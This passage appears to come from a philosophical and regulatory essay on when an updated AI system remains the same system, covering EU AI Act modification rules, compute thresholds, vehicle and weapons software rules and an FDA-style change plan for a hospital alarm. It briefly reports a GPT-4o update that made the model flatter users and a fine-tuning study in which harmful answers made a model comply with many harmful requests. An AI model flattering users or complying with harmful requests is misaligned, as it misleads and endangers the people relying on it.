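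A product's name does not reliably show what is inside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights. Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards that block certain requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted users. Anthropic states which configuration it used in each test. This is necessary because a test of how Mythos answers a question about a virus may not apply to Fable.

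Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable, combined two models under one name. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it automatically passed some high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A chemistry question might therefore go to different weights than a history question. This needn't be a defect, and Anthropic disclosed it, but tests of the main model alone would not have covered the whole mechanism, which consisted of two models and the program that chose between them.

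### How the six criteria apply

The table applies the six criteria for sameness to these cases. It compares each component before and after the change, except in the last row, which compares two products.

| Case | Weights | Design and training | Outputs | Responsiveness profile | Internal computation | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Different | New reward signal | Different | Different | Unknown | Same |
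| Claude compiler fault, August 2025 | Same | Same | Sometimes different | Less reliable | Same within the network | Same |
| Claude Code reasoning bug, March 2026 | Same | Same | Different in resumed sessions | Different in resumed sessions | Same within the network | Same |
| Waymo's August 2025 release | Unknown | New prediction method | Different near school buses | Different near school buses | Partly different | Same |
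| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Terra | Different | Unknown | Different | Unknown until tested | Unknown | Same |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Same | Same | Different on risky requests | Different on risky requests | Same within the network | Different |

Judged by role, even the flattering GPT-4o was the same mechanism as its predecessor, so the criterion is as loose in practice as it was for the alarm. The weights criterion fails in both Claude cases. The responsiveness profile comes closest to what the companies cared about. OpenAI meant its update to change the model's outputs, and withdrew it because the model had begun to respond to the wrong things. Waymo likewise expected its cars to drive differently after August, but not to pull away early from a stopped school bus.

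The companies recognised these changes in profile only after users had run into them. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce what happened when someone resumed a session after an hour away. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release, and Anthropic has said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

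## What certification rules count as the same system

Regulators have to specify in advance which changes a company may make under an existing approval and which need a new one, because they can't wait to see what an update does to users. Their rules therefore show how institutions decide whether a system is still the same when time and evidence are limited. The rules also show which tests people find workable and who gets to apply them, though they can't prove that two mechanisms are the same.

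### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and AI in medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (roughly, the company that sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places medical devices in the second group, so a ward alarm would probably belong there.

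If someone changes the system later, the main legal question is whether the change is a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, sets out the test. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also do one of two things:

- affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or
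- alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system that undergoes such a change "should be considered to be a new AI system". In its 2024 wording, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment even if the same customer keeps using the system. However, CERRE points out that the EU's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers skip tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect, as the hospital could after the May update.

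This test does not depend on whether the weights are identical. The recital gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may count, and CERRE wants regulators to consider changes to a system's instructions, safety filters and human oversight as well as to the model. This broader scope fits the alarm because its fault in May was in one line of code.

The recital covers any change that "may" affect compliance, while the definition covers only a change that does. Under the recital, the vendor has to reassess the alarm whenever an update might affect compliance. Under the definition, it has to reassess only if the update does affect compliance, but finding that out for a retrained network usually means running the tests anyway. The definition carries more legal weight, because recitals only help people interpret a law. The recital's wording is better suited to fine-tuning, since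 nobody can tell what an update will do by inspecting the new weights.

If two vendors release the same line of code and only one described it in its initial assessment, the words "foreseen or planned" may make the change a substantial modification for the other vendor alone, though their alarms now behave identically. This makes more sense as a rule about responsibility than as an account of what makes a mechanism the same, because one vendor examined the change before accepting it. But it also gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can, and CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. As with the medical director's statement in January, broad wording doesn't show that anyone understood every update it covers.

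Article 43 has an exception for systems that keep learning in use. Changes to such a system and its performance aren't substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to the recital, the provider must also have assessed them. That assessment matters for the hospital's second alarm, whose threshold rises with every dismissed page. Its provider could describe the learning rule in a sentence, and every rise would then be fixed in advance, including the one that silences the alarm for good. A provider who assessed the rule's effects would discover this before selling the alarm and could cap the threshold at, say, 0.70, so that the patient who scored 0.80 would have got help.

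In most cases, the provider is the first to judge whether its updated system is still the same system. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, providers also carry out the conformity assessment themselves, with no outside assessor. National authorities can challenge them later, but providers have an obvious interest in deciding that the system is still the same.

A customer can also become the provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system. The hospital fine-tuned its alarm in March, so it might have taken on the provider's duties. The vendor would have to help with the new assessment, but CERRE finds no direct duty on the hospital to tell the vendor about the change. The vendor might then write its May update without knowing how the fine-tuning had changed the alarm.

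In a harder example from CERRE, also set in a hospital, an AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system, an alarm on the ward, uses that estimate to set its sensitivity to changes in the patient's condition. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan fixed in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The scores sent to the alarm now have a different meaning, so the alarm may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Perhaps neither system has undergone a substantial modification, but explaining why the alarm did not sound one night would require counting both systems as part of the mechanism.

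The law uses another test for systems already on the market when the duties begin. Most of them come under the high-risk rules only after "significant changes in their designs". A vendor could therefore keep an old alarm outside the rules by leaving its design unchanged, even if a better design would help patients.

### A third of the original computation

For general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, the European Commission measures the size of a change by the computation it takes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much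 computation trained the original, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

This is a high threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it. A rough calculation shows how far below it harmful fine-tuning can fall. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Kaplan fine-tuned a model with 9 billion weights on answers to 6,000 medical questions. If each question and answer came to 300 tokens, and the model went through them once, the training took about

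6 × (9 × 10⁹) × 6,000 × 300 ≈ 10¹⁷ operations

The lower of the two fallback thresholds is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, over 300,000 times as many as this training used. Yet when all the answers were harmful, the training made the model comply with far more harmful requests.

The threshold applies only when someone other than the original provider trains the model further. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider never produces a new model, however much computation it uses. Under this rule, the flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025 was the same model as the version before it, because OpenAI trained both.

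The Commission's test uses the amount of computation to decide who must document a model and answer to regulators for it. This is defensible, because a company can work out its position before it starts training, and the original provider can't escape its duties by renaming its product. But the amount of computation is very poor evidence about which reasons a model responds to, so a hospital would be wrong to use it to decide which old test results still apply.

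### Vehicles, aircraft and weapons

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates to vehicles in countries that apply it, including the UK. Regulators there approve vehicles by type, and each approval covers every car of that type. Vehicles belong to the same type if they share the manufacturer's designation and don't differ in the essential design of their update processes, according to Glama's *UN R156*. Cars of the same type can therefore run different software. This comes close to identifying a system by its learning rule and staff instead of its present settings.

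The regulation uses an identification number, the RXSWIN, for the software relevant to a particular approval. itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects the existing approval or requires an extension, and be able to show which software versions a number covers. The number has to change only if the update leads to an extension or a new approval. Two cars with the same number are therefore alike in the respects that the approval covers, but their code may differ.

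Such a number would have been somewhat useful to the school district in Austin, which couldn't tell from the roadside which software a Waymo car was running, but the United States doesn't use the UN's approval system. Even under that system, cars with and without Waymo's fix would have had the same number if the fix had needed no new approval. The number also belongs to the vehicle's approval rather than to each part. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group was still discussing in May 2026 whether to apply it to components.

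Aviation regulators have been more cautious about learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on machine learning in systems that assist or cooperate with people. It covers models that engineers train and then freeze before approval, but not learning in operation. An aircraft maker who retrains a model on the ground therefore has a fixed version to test and submit. EASA has proposed extending the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems whose human user may be absent. The extension would not necessarily cover learning in flight, since engineers can train a model by reinforcement and then freeze it.

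Freezing a component avoids the question of what to hold fixed while it learns, but a frozen model can't adjust when flying conditions or equipment change, so somebody has to notice when it is out of date. Freezing is easier to carry out in aviation than on a hospital ward because airlines, manufacturers and regulators have long experience of grounding and modifying aircraft.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Any change to a weapon after its initial operational testing requires more testing. Testers run a regression test on the software to check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features, and they look for new operating states, such as a new way of moving from searching to firing.

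This rule has the lowest threshold, since it doesn't exempt changes that the developer considers minor. A weapon that kept learning in the field might keep entering untested states and would need to be retested repeatedly. The rule requires evidence about the changed weapon but doesn't settle whether it is the same weapon, and a commander who relies on the weapon doesn't need that settled either. The 2023 edition also requires technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and understand, which Scharre (2023) notes is new since the rise of deep learning. A weapon that passed every regression test could still fail the tracing condition if nobody understood the change.

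### Change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has the method best suited to the hospital's alarm. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve future changes to an AI device together with the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact.

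Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each. A change outside the plan may still need a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. The FDA therefore decides in advance which changes are acceptable, and the manufacturer later decides whether a particular update is one of them. The guidance is not binding, but it describes what the agency expects to see from manufacturers.

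The hospital could write a similar plan with its vendor. The numbers below are invented. The test set contains the records of 1,000 patients who deteriorated.

| Term | What the plan requires |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining of the existing network only, with the same inputs, threshold and surrounding software |
| Permitted data | This hospital's records from the past two years |
| Minimum sensitivity | Pages for at least 95% of the test patients, and at least 90% in each listed group, such as painkiller overdoses |
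| Limit on regressions | Newly misses at most 10 of the patients whom the January version caught |
| Limit on false pages | At most 10% more than the January version |
| Duty to notify | Two weeks' notice to the director and nurses, with a description of the patients newly missed |

An alarm that paged for every patient would have perfect sensitivity and no regressions, so the plan needs a limit on false pages. It also needs a limit on regressions, because a new version could miss no more patients than the old one but miss different ones.

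The plan permits changes like the March fine-tuning, but the new version would still have to pass the tests. Those tests could catch the alarm's new dependence on ordered blood tests only if the listed groups included patients who deteriorated before any doctor ordered one. The May update falls outside the plan because it changes the surrounding software, although it leaves every weight unchanged. The September version swap also falls outside the plan. The hospital could still accept either change, but someone would have to examine and approve it separately.

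### An approved range in place of identity

With a plan, the staff can use a list of permitted changes and a set of test patients to decide whether a change is within what the director approved. They no longer have to decide whether the retrained alarm is the same mechanism as January's.

A range also avoids a logical problem: sameness can't be defined by small differences, because they add up. Each version either meets the terms or doesn't, regardless of the previous version. Under the plan, the director has accepted any two versions within the range, but they can still differ noticeably, so the plan doesn't make them the same mechanism.

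The hospital staff must still run the network on the test patients after every update, because January's results can't show that a retrained network meets the terms. But they don't have to reconsider January's judgement about how good an alarm needs to be and which failures are unacceptable.

This fits Fischer and Ravizza's account fairly well. They ask people to take responsibility for a kind of mechanism, and the plan describes a kind in terms the staff can check. It also gives the director evidence about that kind. She gets notice, unlike Mary, whose surgeon changed her opinions in secret.

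Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean a way in which an act comes about, so there would be a good objection to a plan made up entirely of test scores, because "any network that passes these tests" describes only results. The alarm's plan also restricts the data, the network and the software around it, so it describes how the alarm comes to respond as it does. If the hospital's plan allowed any replacement network with good enough scores, the director would be accepting a policy for buying alarms. She could be responsible for that policy, but it is much less plausible that she would have taken responsibility for a single kind of mechanism.

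She also has to be willing to reconsider her acceptance in light of new evidence. Suppose an update meets every term of the plan, but she learns that the alarm has started to miss patients whom no doctor is worried about. She can't use the plan as an excuse to leave the alarm running. A good plan would let her stop an update even if it had passed all its tests.

### Whether permitted changes can accumulate

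A company could divide one large change into many small ones, each too minor to count as substantial. A CERRE report suggests that the AI Act guard against this with a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the report appeared, and the report's general advice that routine updates should stay outside the rule suits such companies. The periodic check would make more work for them, and CERRE wants regulators to take that into account.

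The alarm's plan limits drift by comparing each version with January's. Even after twenty updates, the alarm can miss no more than ten of the test patients whom the January version caught. But this comparison becomes less useful as treatments and patients change, so the hospital might renew the plan each year with the current version as the new baseline. The misses could then accumulate, and after five such years the alarm could miss up to 50 test patients whom the first version caught.

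That is a lot of patients, but unlike with silent updates, the director can see at each renewal how far the alarm has drifted from the original version and can refuse to go further. Renewal may become a formality. To prevent this, the hospital could keep the January version and include it in every yearly comparison.

### Whether the tests cover the right reasons

A poor version of the alarm may pass a small test by chance. Suppose the test set includes 20 patients with painkiller overdoses, and the alarm must catch at least 18 of them to reach 90%. A version that catches only 80% in the long run still has a 21% chance of passing. If the vendor trained ten equally poor versions and tested each on 20 new patients, the chance that at least one would pass is about 90%. With 200 patients, one such version would pass less than once in a thousand attempts. The plan should therefore set a minimum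 size for each patient group and require the vendor to report failed attempts.

More patients won't help if nobody has listed the relevant group, such as patients with loose sensors. In that case, a plan with only tests would have let the May update through, while the plan in the table stops it. Limits on what the vendor may change give some protection against failures the tests don't cover, which is a reason to keep the permitted changes narrow even if broader ones would pass the same tests.

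Even with narrow limits, retraining still carries risk because it can affect patients very different from those in the new data. The hospital could add a term that suspends the plan whenever the alarm misses a patient from a group not on the list. The suspension would come too late for that patient, but it would stop the vendor from relying on tests that have proved incomplete.

### Legal duties and moral responsibility

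All these rules assign legal duties, and someone can have a legal duty or owe compensation without being morally responsible. Many product liability laws make a manufacturer pay for a defect that reasonable care would not have revealed. The legally responsible party is also usually a company, while tracing has to lead to at least one human. A vendor could be the provider in law even if all its engineers thought the alarm's safety was someone else's concern.

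Conversely, if the May update were legally minor, the vendor would need no new approval for it. A lawyer might truthfully tell the engineer who wrote the update that the alarm was still the same product, but that would not explain why she hadn't tested it on patients with loose sensors.

So a regulator's verdict can't settle who is morally responsible. A plan can still help by giving the director notice of each update and a right to refuse it. If she reads that the new version misses ten patients with kidney disease and she doesn't tell the nurses, she can't later claim she couldn't have known. If the vendor leaves those patients out of its notice, she has a good excuse, and whoever decided to leave them out is seriously at fault.
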